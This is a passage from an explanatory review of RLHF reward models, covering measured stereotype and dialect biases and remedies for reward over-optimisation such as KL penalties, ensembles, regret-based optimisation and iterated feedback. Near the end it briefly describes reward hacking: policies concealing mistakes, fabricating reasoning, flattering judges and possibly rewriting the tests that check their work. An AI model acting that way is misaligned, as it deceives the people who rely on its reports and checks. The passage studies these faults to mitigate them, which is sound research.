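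Skywork-8B, one of the leading reward models, seems to pass this test overall, but not when the results are split by type. The percentages below are converted from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

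The other four leading models studied closely had broadly similar profiles. All five preferred the stereotype for gender and the anti-stereotype for religion, but with only 78 pairs, the religion result was statistically clear for just one model. Among all 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 preferred stereotypes about professions, and none preferred the opposite in either category. On race, seven leaned towards the stereotype and seven towards the anti-stereotype.

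Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on RewardBench, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked whether higher-ranked models are less biased. Across the 24 models with published scores, higher-ranked models tended to be more accurate at recognising safe and moral answers (a rank correlation of 0.80) and better at avoiding stereotypes of race (0.56) and religion (0.52). They did not tend to be better at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37, not statistically significant). Dedicated reward models preferred gender stereotypes at every level of the ranking.

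Even for race and religion, the benchmark may not be the explanation. The relationship disappeared when the researchers compared only models from the same base family. This fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from pretraining, but doesn't prove that they do, because models in the same family also tend to share size, age and preference data.

A second test of gender bias, WinoGender, gave different results. It uses pairs of sentences about people in various occupations that are identical except for the pronoun. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B, another leading model, scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference for either pronoun, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, at 67%. Pronoun preference and stereotyping are separate faults, so a developer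 who tests for only one can easily miss the other.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. Four of the five leading models scored a stereotyped but coherent continuation higher than an irrelevant sentence in 87 to 95% of pairs, as a model that takes account of context should. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. A developer who used it for best-of-n could select answers unrelated to the question.

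But that result depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, InternLM2-7B preferred the coherent sentence in 87% of pairs, and its overall preference against stereotypes became a slight preference for them. A similar instruction cut Skywork-8B's preference for male pronouns from 73% to 61%. The largest change was in a test of everyday moral judgement, where a different prompt raised one reward model's accuracy from 39% to nearly 100%. A reward model can therefore look much more or less biased under one prompt format than it would in another setting.

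The percentages also don't show how large the score differences were. A reward model that prefers the stereotype in 64% of pairs by a hundredth of a point would barely change a policy, whereas a one-point margin could change it a great deal at a low KL weight. The reward can also make stereotyped answers more common only if the policy already produces some, and test authors wrote these sentences to contain stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not tune a policy on any of the reward models, so their results show which preferences tuning could amplify but not how a tuned model would behave.

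## Do those biases reach the behaviour of the tuned model?

A biased reward model harms users only if tuning carries the bias into the answers they get. Finding bias in a chatbot doesn't prove that this happened, because the bias may come from pretraining. To attribute it to preference tuning, researchers have to test the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after preference tuning, because SFT can also change behaviour a great deal. As with calibration, many comparisons measure only the combined effect of all the training after pretraining.

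### One set of models, tested at each stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did separate the stages. They trained three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and a Llama model (7 billion) to imitate the preferred answers in about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each resulting model. The percentage changes in the table are relative and averaged across the four models and both methods.

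| Test | What it measured | Change over all stages | Where most of the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | agreement with stereotyped statements | up 150%, from under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Truthfulness | correct choices on TruthfulQA | down 25% | SFT |
| Wrongdoing | wrong actions the model failed to recognise | down 31%, from 56.8% to about 39% | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Privacy | private details revealed on request | up 12% | PPO or DPO |
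| Toxicity | the most toxic of five continuations | hardly any | small rise with SFT, small fall with PPO or DPO |

These results often give only weak support to the claim that preference tuning makes models biased, because most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes happened before PPO or DPO began. Human preferences still played some part, since the models imitated answers that annotators had chosen.

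The toxicity result shows how the two kinds of training can differ. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers in the data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT imitates the preferred answers, toxic ones included. PPO and DPO learn from the difference between the two groups, which favours less toxic text and roughly cancelled out the effect of SFT.

### A test that counts "yes"

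For the stereotype test, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with each of 1,152 statements about 24 social groups. The model had to choose "Yes" or "No", and they counted the "yes" answers. For the wrongdoing test, they used the same format to ask whether each of 983 actions, such as looking at another student's exam, was morally wrong. All of them were, so "yes" was always correct.

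A model that answered "yes" to everything would therefore get the worst possible score for stereotypes and a perfect score for recognising wrongdoing. Since "yes" became more common on both tests, a general tendency to agree could explain some of both the apparent harm and the apparent benefit. Including statements that contradict stereotypes and descriptions of harmless actions would have distinguished this tendency from real changes in stereotyping and in recognising wrongdoing.

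Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason for the stereotype result, and in one chart they label the score an "Agreeability Index". They don't raise the same doubt about the ethics result. The privacy test is also consistent with a habit of compliance, because they gave the model someone's phone number, told it the number was private, and then asked for it.

The size of the increase may also be misleading, because the researchers recorded only the model's most probable answer. If training raised the probability of "yes" from 45% to 55% on every statement, measured agreement would jump from 0 to 100%. A much smaller shift in the probabilities could therefore double the score.

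These models are also small and old by current standards. Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly, because earlier work had not found them more trustworthy in these respects, but they didn't test any. They also point out that hh-rlhf is a general-purpose dataset, whereas some developers have used proprietary datasets with extra safety labels.

Li and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to individual training examples. Their method estimates how a model's loss on test answers would change if one example had more weight in training. The estimates mostly matched expectations for examples that looked harmful to a human reader. They suggest removing such examples, but don't report training a model without them.

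### Judging a speaker by a tweet

Asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype tests for *overt* bias, because the question names the group. A model shows *covert* bias when it treats people differently because of a cue, such as how they write, even though nobody has mentioned a group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for both in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

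Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American Language (AAL), which they call African American English, or in mainstream English. They then asked what sort of person would say this and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

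One version of the test paired each of 2,019 tweets with a translation into the other dialect with the same meaning. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up". Another version used unrelated tweets in each dialect, because speakers of the two dialects also differ in what they talk about. The two versions gave broadly the same results.

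The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. The words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 most strongly associated with AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Overall, the models' covert associations were more negative than those recorded in any of the human studies. When the prompt openly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive words, such as "brilliant".

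Dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAL speakers and 62.1% of mainstream speakers. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAL speakers and 22.8% of mainstream speakers. They also matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. No court would decide a case this way, but some employers already use automated analysis of applicants' social media posts.

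A general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't explain the results well. Hofmann and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Appalachian English and on text with random errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes that AAL produced.

### What human feedback changed

To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the models' top adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for overt associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For covert associations, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

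The gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened from 1.37 points in GPT-3 to 2.08 in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback exacerbates this gap, but it widened only because the overt associations improved. The comparison gives no evidence that human feedback made covert bias worse. It also isn't strong evidence that covert bias stayed the same, because it used only nine prompts and GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than human feedback.

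Still, there are good reasons to expect preference tuning to miss this kind of bias. Hofmann and colleagues think the bias comes from pretraining text, which includes parodies of the dialect, and that developers remove overt racism because they know about it. They note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

The form of the data adds to the problem, because annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and don't see how the model would have answered somebody else. They can reject an answer that contains an insult, but they can't tell when the model would have suggested a better job to a person who wrote differently.

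The ideal solution to the RLHF objective shows what follows from this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the same request in two dialects, let $O(x)$ be the odds of one particular answer over another, and let $\Delta r(x)$ be the difference between those answers' rewards. Then

$$\log\frac{O^{*}(x_1)}{O^{*}(x_2)} \;=\; \log\frac{O_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{O_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)} \;+\; \frac{\Delta r(x_1) - \Delta r(x_2)}{\beta}$$

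If the reward model treats the two dialects identically, the last term is zero and tuning leaves the ratio of the odds unchanged.

Suppose a reference model convicts at the rates Hofmann and colleagues measured, 68.7% for AAL speakers and 62.1% for others. The odds of conviction are then 1.34 times as high for AAL speakers. If acquittal earns one extra point of reward in either dialect, tuning at β = 1 lowers the conviction rates to 45% and 38%, and tuning at β = 0.25 lowers them to 3.9% and 2.9%. There are far fewer convictions at β = 0.25, but the odds are still 1.34 times as high for AAL speakers.

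An impartial reward therefore preserves the reference model's bias. Removing that bias at β = 1 would require the extra reward for acquittal to be 0.29 points larger for AAL speakers. Real reward models aren't impartial, and their errors can widen the gap, especially at a low KL weight.

### Dialect bias in later models

Newer work still finds covert dialect bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models with adjectives relevant to housing. The models associated text in AAL and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative adjectives than text with the same meaning in mainstream American English. The stereotypes differed between the two vernaculars. In some contexts, the models favoured a more prestigious Nigerian variety of English over mainstream American English, so the speaker's nationality and race can't be the whole explanation.

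A model's bias may depend on how texts are presented to it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) has models rate the writers of paired tweets, either separately or together, and reports that rating them together increases the bias. That would matter to an employer who uses a model to compare applicants.

Language models don't express positive overt stereotypes as consistently as the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of RLHF, found that all the models it tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group.

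### When "black" means a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where training after pretraining apparently made a covert bias much worse. The researchers compared the pretrained Llama 3 70B with its released chat version, using prompts matched for wording and length. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to a revolver and white to a wallet. In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

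| Type of prompt | Pretrained model | Chat version | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues suspected that the chat version avoided racial stereotypes only when it took the subject to be race. In a list of words to pair, "black" could equally mean the colour.

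They tested this on the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. They recorded the model's internal activations for "black" and "white" in a pairing prompt and copied them into a second prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Then they measured how far this shifted the probability of each answer:

$$\text{race-blind score} = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

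The chat version scored 0.19, the same as when the pairing prompt explicitly labelled the words as colours. The pretrained model scored −0.02, so it represented the colour and race meanings about equally. When the prompt used first names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the chat version scored −0.35, so it could represent race when the cue was clear.

Making race more prominent reduced the bias. The smaller chat model paired "black" with the negative word 97.3% of the time. The rate fell to 71.2% when Sun and colleagues inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", and to about 42% when they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial.

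The same fine-tuning reduced the model's agreement with explicit stereotypes. Agreement fell from 61.1% to 11.5% when the researchers changed only the earlier layers of the network. When they changed the later layers or all the layers, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time. Since agreement was 61.1% before this fine-tuning, the low explicit bias of the 70-billion-parameter chat model doesn't extend to the smaller model in the same family.

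The 91.4% result is debatable evidence of racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. But the large chat model gave nearly the same result, 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that the words were colours, and English has many negative associations with black as a colour. With first names, the figure was 38.5%, below the 50% that an unbiased model would score. The dialect results are harder to explain this way, because a tweet's grammar has no second meaning as the word "black" does.

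The experiment also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the chat version of Llama 3 went through both SFT and preference tuning. The two versions do share their pretraining, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Following a dialect gap through training

A model can also make more mistakes for some people than for others. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the source of such a gap using pairs of reasoning problems in AAL and mainstream English. Models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, including GPT-5.5, all reasoned worse on the AAL versions.

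One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokeniser, which splits text into the units that a model reads. A tokeniser may have a single token for "building" but need three for "buildin'", and AAL needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. Yang bypassed this splitting by feeding nine models one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how the tokeniser splits words at the time of use doesn't explain it.

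At least part of the difference between the dialects comes before preference tuning, because pretrained models already handled them differently. Their loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on AAL, so they gave a typical token only 57% as much probability. Yang also compared the direction in which training on each text would push a model's weights. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the AAL and mainstream English versions of one problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in mainstream English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream problem had about the same effect as translating it into AAL.

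Yang then gave ten reward models the same problem in both dialects, each time with the same correct answer. On average, they scored the mainstream version 0.43 points higher for algorithm problems, but the AAL version 0.08 points higher for logic and 0.14 higher for planning, with no clear difference for mathematics. The direction could also change with training. One Llama-based reward model scored mainstream English 0.41 points higher, while a counterpart built on an instruction-tuned model scored AAL 0.19 points higher.

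The result changed again when Yang used tokens as one-word answers to a fixed question. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts. Yang concludes that reward models' preferences are too unstable to correct the gaps left by pretraining.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores for whole problems are weak evidence of what tuning would do. They compare one answer under two prompts, and a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the ideal RLHF solution. Mire and colleagues' test is more informative because it compared better and worse answers to the same prompt.

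In the finished models, AAL reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Random character errors and translation into other languages each reduced it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. But Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't show at which stage the gap arises.

### Opinions after tuning

Preference tuning can also affect the opinions a model expresses. Li and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and others, which found that models, especially larger ones, tended to express stronger political views after RLHF. Averaging annotators' votes would help explain this.

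A model can express a narrower range of opinions without knowing less about what people think. In their study of model merging, Hu and colleagues used SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the distribution of people's responses. The pretrained model scored 7.7 and the tuned one 18.2, so tuning helped. The best mixture of the two scored 20.4, which suggests tuning had also hidden some of what the pretrained model could contribute.

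### The biases that fall

Preference tuning has worked best against biases that a reader can recognise in a single answer. Toxic text is one example, judging by the ToxiGen scores in the merging study, although those scores reflect all the training after pretraining, not just preference tuning.

Hostility towards outsiders is another of these biases. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate model classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. In the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". In web text written by people, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%.

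The researchers then compared pretrained models with tuned versions from the same families. Models tuned to follow instructions were less hostile towards "them", but no less favourable towards "us". Preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 Chat and a DPO-tuned version of Llama 2, tended to show less of both biases. This is evidence against the view that tuning generally makes social bias worse.

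But the preference-tuned models received a different prompt. Most chat models couldn't complete a bare "We are", so the researchers added text from the web as context. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the added context reduced bias in some and increased both biases in Google's text-bison. The prompt may therefore account for some of the improvement. The preference-tuned models had usually been through SFT as well.

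The choice of training text can strongly affect this bias. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-2 and BLOOM families to imitate tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are". Afterwards, they were 550% higher. When the researchers repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 without the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences, the biases in favour of "we" and against "they" both fell to about their original level or lower.

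A filter like this can work because each hostile sentence can be recognised on its own. Dialect bias is harder to filter out, because a low-status job suggestion looks harmless until someone compares it with what the model suggests to a speaker of another dialect.

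## What keeps over-optimisation in check, and at what cost?

Counterfactual pairs, penalties for agreement, model merging and group-specific rewards each correct one known fault. Developers also need some protection against faults nobody has found yet. General remedies either limit how far the policy can move or change the reward so that its errors do less damage. They reduce the improvement from tuning or require more computation or human labour, and none has removed over-optimisation entirely.

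### Staying close to the reference model

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty and early stopping had much the same effect on the gold reward. Both keep the policy near the answers that the reward model scores most reliably, which also stops it from reaching real improvements further away.

But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, even though its answers are no better than that model's.

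Suppose a reward model overrates a few answers by at least $t$ points, and that these answers make up a share $q$ of the reference model's output. A new policy gives them with probability $p = 10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10 points whatever the value of $t$, and the KL divergence is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The table compares a heavy tail, where $q = 1/t^3$, with a light one, where $q = e^{-t}$.

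| Size of error, $t$ | Share of the new policy's answers, $p$ | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy does best by exploiting ever larger and rarer errors. In the bottom row, 99.9% of its answers are the same as before, so their quality has hardly changed. At β = 1, the penalty removes only 0.02 of the 10 points. With a light tail, it removes nearly all of them, because huge errors are so rare that making them even slightly common incurs a large penalty.

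The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Current reward models also seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with an open 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the original model and raised its average score by less than 0.03 points. They couldn't search every possible string, so larger errors may exist.

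Under a second theorem, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. True quality eventually falls in Gao and colleagues' curves, so at least one condition must fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers whose errors raised their scores, so the average quality of the selected answers stays below 1 however strict the selection is.

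A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. This is harmless if extreme scores carry no information, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

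$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The scores from several reward models can be combined by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose five reward models all give a sound answer 2 points, while four of them give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 8. The bad answer wins on the average, 2.4 to 2, but loses on the lowest score, 1 to 2. The third method subtracts λ times the variance, which is 7.84 for the bad answer and zero for the sound one. With λ at 0.5, the bad answer scores about −1.5 and the sound answer still scores 2.

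Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n at up to 12,500 draws, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimisation did not occur when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised disagreement among its models, but it did occur when they used the plain average with noisy labels.

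Coste and colleagues found that PPO still over-optimised the ensembles somewhat without a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent this, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing over-optimisation took a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold reward.

All five members started from the same pretrained model, so they may share its mistakes. If each member independently has a 20% chance of overrating a certain kind of answer, all five will overrate it only 0.03% of the time. If they inherited the mistake from the pretrained model, they could all overrate it 20% of the time, and using the lowest score would not prevent the error.

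Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this at Google by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. They trained five reward models from each one, mostly on human preferences. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on answers that a policy had optimised, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Two reward models from different runs picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time.

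More varied ensembles of reward models worked better. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and up to 64 draws, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Under PPO, separately pretrained ensembles also led to the fewest declines in quality.

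Even these ensembles had shared weaknesses. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after PPO against an ensemble, about 50% were. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate the same way far from their training data, so a disagreement penalty can't detect errors that every member makes.

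Pretraining each model separately is far too expensive for most developers, and even an ordinary ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, such as several scoring heads on one shared network, small trainable add-ons to a common model, and a single reward model made by averaging the weights of several. These designs save money by sharing more of the network, so they do little to reduce errors from pretraining.

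### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

An ensemble uses a handful of possible reward models. Robust optimisation instead covers every reward function within some distance of the learned one, and usually chooses the policy whose lowest reward across that set is highest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious and propose minimising the largest possible regret instead. Regret is the difference between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function.

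Suppose answer A has a learned reward of 1 and answer B has a learned reward of 0, and the true rewards could differ from these by 2 points in total.

| How often the policy gives A | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| always | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% of the time | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% of the time | −0.50 | 1.50 |

A policy that always gives A would earn −1 if A is really worth 2 points less than its reward-model score. Splitting the answers evenly halves that loss, so the usual version chooses an even split, even though the reward model scored A higher. Under regret, an even split does badly if A is really worth 3, because the policy earns 1.5 when it could have earned 3. The regret version therefore gives A 75% of the time, which hedges against error but still uses the reward model's ranking.

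In practice, the regret version adds a bonus to the ordinary GRPO reward that favours answers the reward model scores highly but the policy seldom gives. The allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested this version without a KL penalty on a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, as a gain over the initial policy, and the proxy reward at that point.

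| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that they compared results at the end of optimisation, when a single reward model may be well past its peak, whereas the results here are each method's peak. An ensemble is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop optimising.

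The regret version's lead is promising but modest, and it depends on how the method is set up. A simpler variant that gives the whole bonus to one answer reached only 1.17. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to set the initial allowance for error and tune other settings, so a developer would need a similarly trustworthy standard to tune against. They prove that the regret version does at least as well as the worst-case version if the learned reward ranks answers correctly, but over-optimisation is most harmful where that ranking is wrong. All the methods could still deteriorate if the policy moved too far.

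### Collecting new comparisons

A more direct remedy is to ask people to judge the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with a small, 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged answers to 1,000 instructions in place of human annotators.

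Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of constant size drawn from every round, helped less. The sample was only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so much of the advantage of pooling probably came from the number of comparisons rather than their variety. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth with all three methods.

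They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With reward models of 70 million parameters, combining them had no clear advantage over using the newest one. At 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the supervised model was safest, though it discarded whatever the policy had learned in earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, which limited what further training could achieve. Starting from a mixture of the old and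 new weights gave steady gains, but it couldn't repair runs that had over-optimised badly.

The benefit of extra rounds faded after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Each round also needs new human labels. These can correct the reward model's mistakes, such as overrating apologies, but they can't correct the annotators' own mistakes. The simulation leaves out annotator mistakes.

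### Updating the reward model without new labels

Retraining a whole reward model in every round takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues propose updating a small part of it throughout training. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations as well as its text. An added component picks out useful information from these activations, and its influence on the score grows during training. R2M updates only this component and the final scoring layer, so it adds little computation.

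Adding R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, by 5.2 to 8.0%. The gain was 2.9 to 6.1% after correcting for answer length, so longer answers may account for some of the improvement. R2M also raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 6.3%.

R2M uses no new human judgements. For each prompt, it treats the answers the reward model has just scored highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected answers. A second term in the loss pushes the scores within each group further apart. This can keep the scores informative when the policy's answers become very similar, but it can't reveal that the ranking was wrong. If the reward model overrates apologies, the apologetic answer becomes the "preferred" one in the next update. The method seems to help overall in tests, but new human comparisons are still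 the safer way to correct a mistaken preference.

### Rewards from models, rubrics and checkers

At least for some tasks, a developer can also replace human comparisons with feedback from a language model. This avoids the shortage of labels and the problem of tired or hurried raters, and it makes new comparisons cheap enough to collect in every round. However, Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that the policy then learns from one model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots and biases.

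Sycophancy is a clear example, because the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose the flattering answer far more often than people did. Suppose a model judge prefers the flattering answer in 80% of comparisons and the reference model gives each answer equally often. Ideal tuning at β = 0.25 would then lead the tuned model to give the flattering answer 99.6% of the time. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with instructions for social harmony.

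A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, so a developer can see why an answer scored well. But the total score can still reward the wrong thing. For the question about South Africa's president, a rubric might give one point each for the right name, a date and advice to check a recent source. An answer with the wrong name, a date and the advice would then beat one with only the right name by two points to one. The developer can fix this by giving wrong answers no credit, if they think of it and the judge can recognise the error. The survey lists rubric grading, reward models and model judges among the settings where a policy can learn to exploit the evaluator's blind spots or conceal mistakes.

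Checking answers automatically avoids more of the failures, because a wrong number fails the check however flattering or confident the answer sounds. But the checks have to be thorough, unlike the two easy tests Wen and colleagues used to reward programs.

Most checkers also ignore how a model reached its answer. According to the survey, a valid derivation and an invented one earn the same reward if they end in the same result, so training can encourage guessing and fabricated reasoning. A model that uses software tools may even be able to rewrite the tests meant to check its work.

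A checker also does not make a model calibrated, because a reward for correctness alone still favours overconfidence. A developer could have the model state its confidence $c$, then subtract the Brier score (the squared error of that confidence) from the reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected deduction is lowest, at 0.21, when $c = 0.7$ and rises to 0.30 if the model claims certainty. This method works only where someone knows the right answer, which excludes most advice, writing and questions of opinion.

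Impartial checking doesn't remove social biases either. A checker that rewards all dialects equally avoids a reward model's preference for one of them, but it leaves the reference model's own dialect bias in place.

### Detecting the decline during training

The gains from ensembles, robust optimisation and repeated rounds were all measured by other models, so the developer of a real product still has to check whether people agree. The proxy reward can't show this, and a second reward model can share the first one's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained two reward models, one to guide the policy and one to measure it. The gap between the two models' scores grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both models had similar pretraining, so the gap probably understated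 the over-optimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. When they instead used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, they found more cases where the win rate fell as the KL divergence rose.

Average scores can also hide the answers that matter most. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards at regular points in training. In every round, the mismatch between them grew again once the policy had moved far enough, even where the average scores had come close. A developer who pays for human judgements should therefore have people judge many of the answers that the reward model scores highest, as well as a random sample.

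Human checks need fairly large samples. Suppose the policy's answers beat the reference model's 60% of the time at one point in training and 55% later. With 100 comparisons at each point, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 5-point drop would be indistinguishable from noise. With 1,000 at each point, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the drop would probably be detectable. The judges should also have more time and better information than the original annotators, or they will approve the same mistakes.

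Simple statistics can give an earlier warning. The share of answers with lists rose from 8% to 50% in Eisenstein and colleagues' policy, and a developer could have spotted that by counting lists every few hundred steps. Length, hedging phrases, apologies and repeated openings are just as easy to count. A developer can use a sudden change to decide which answers to read, though it doesn't prove that quality has fallen.

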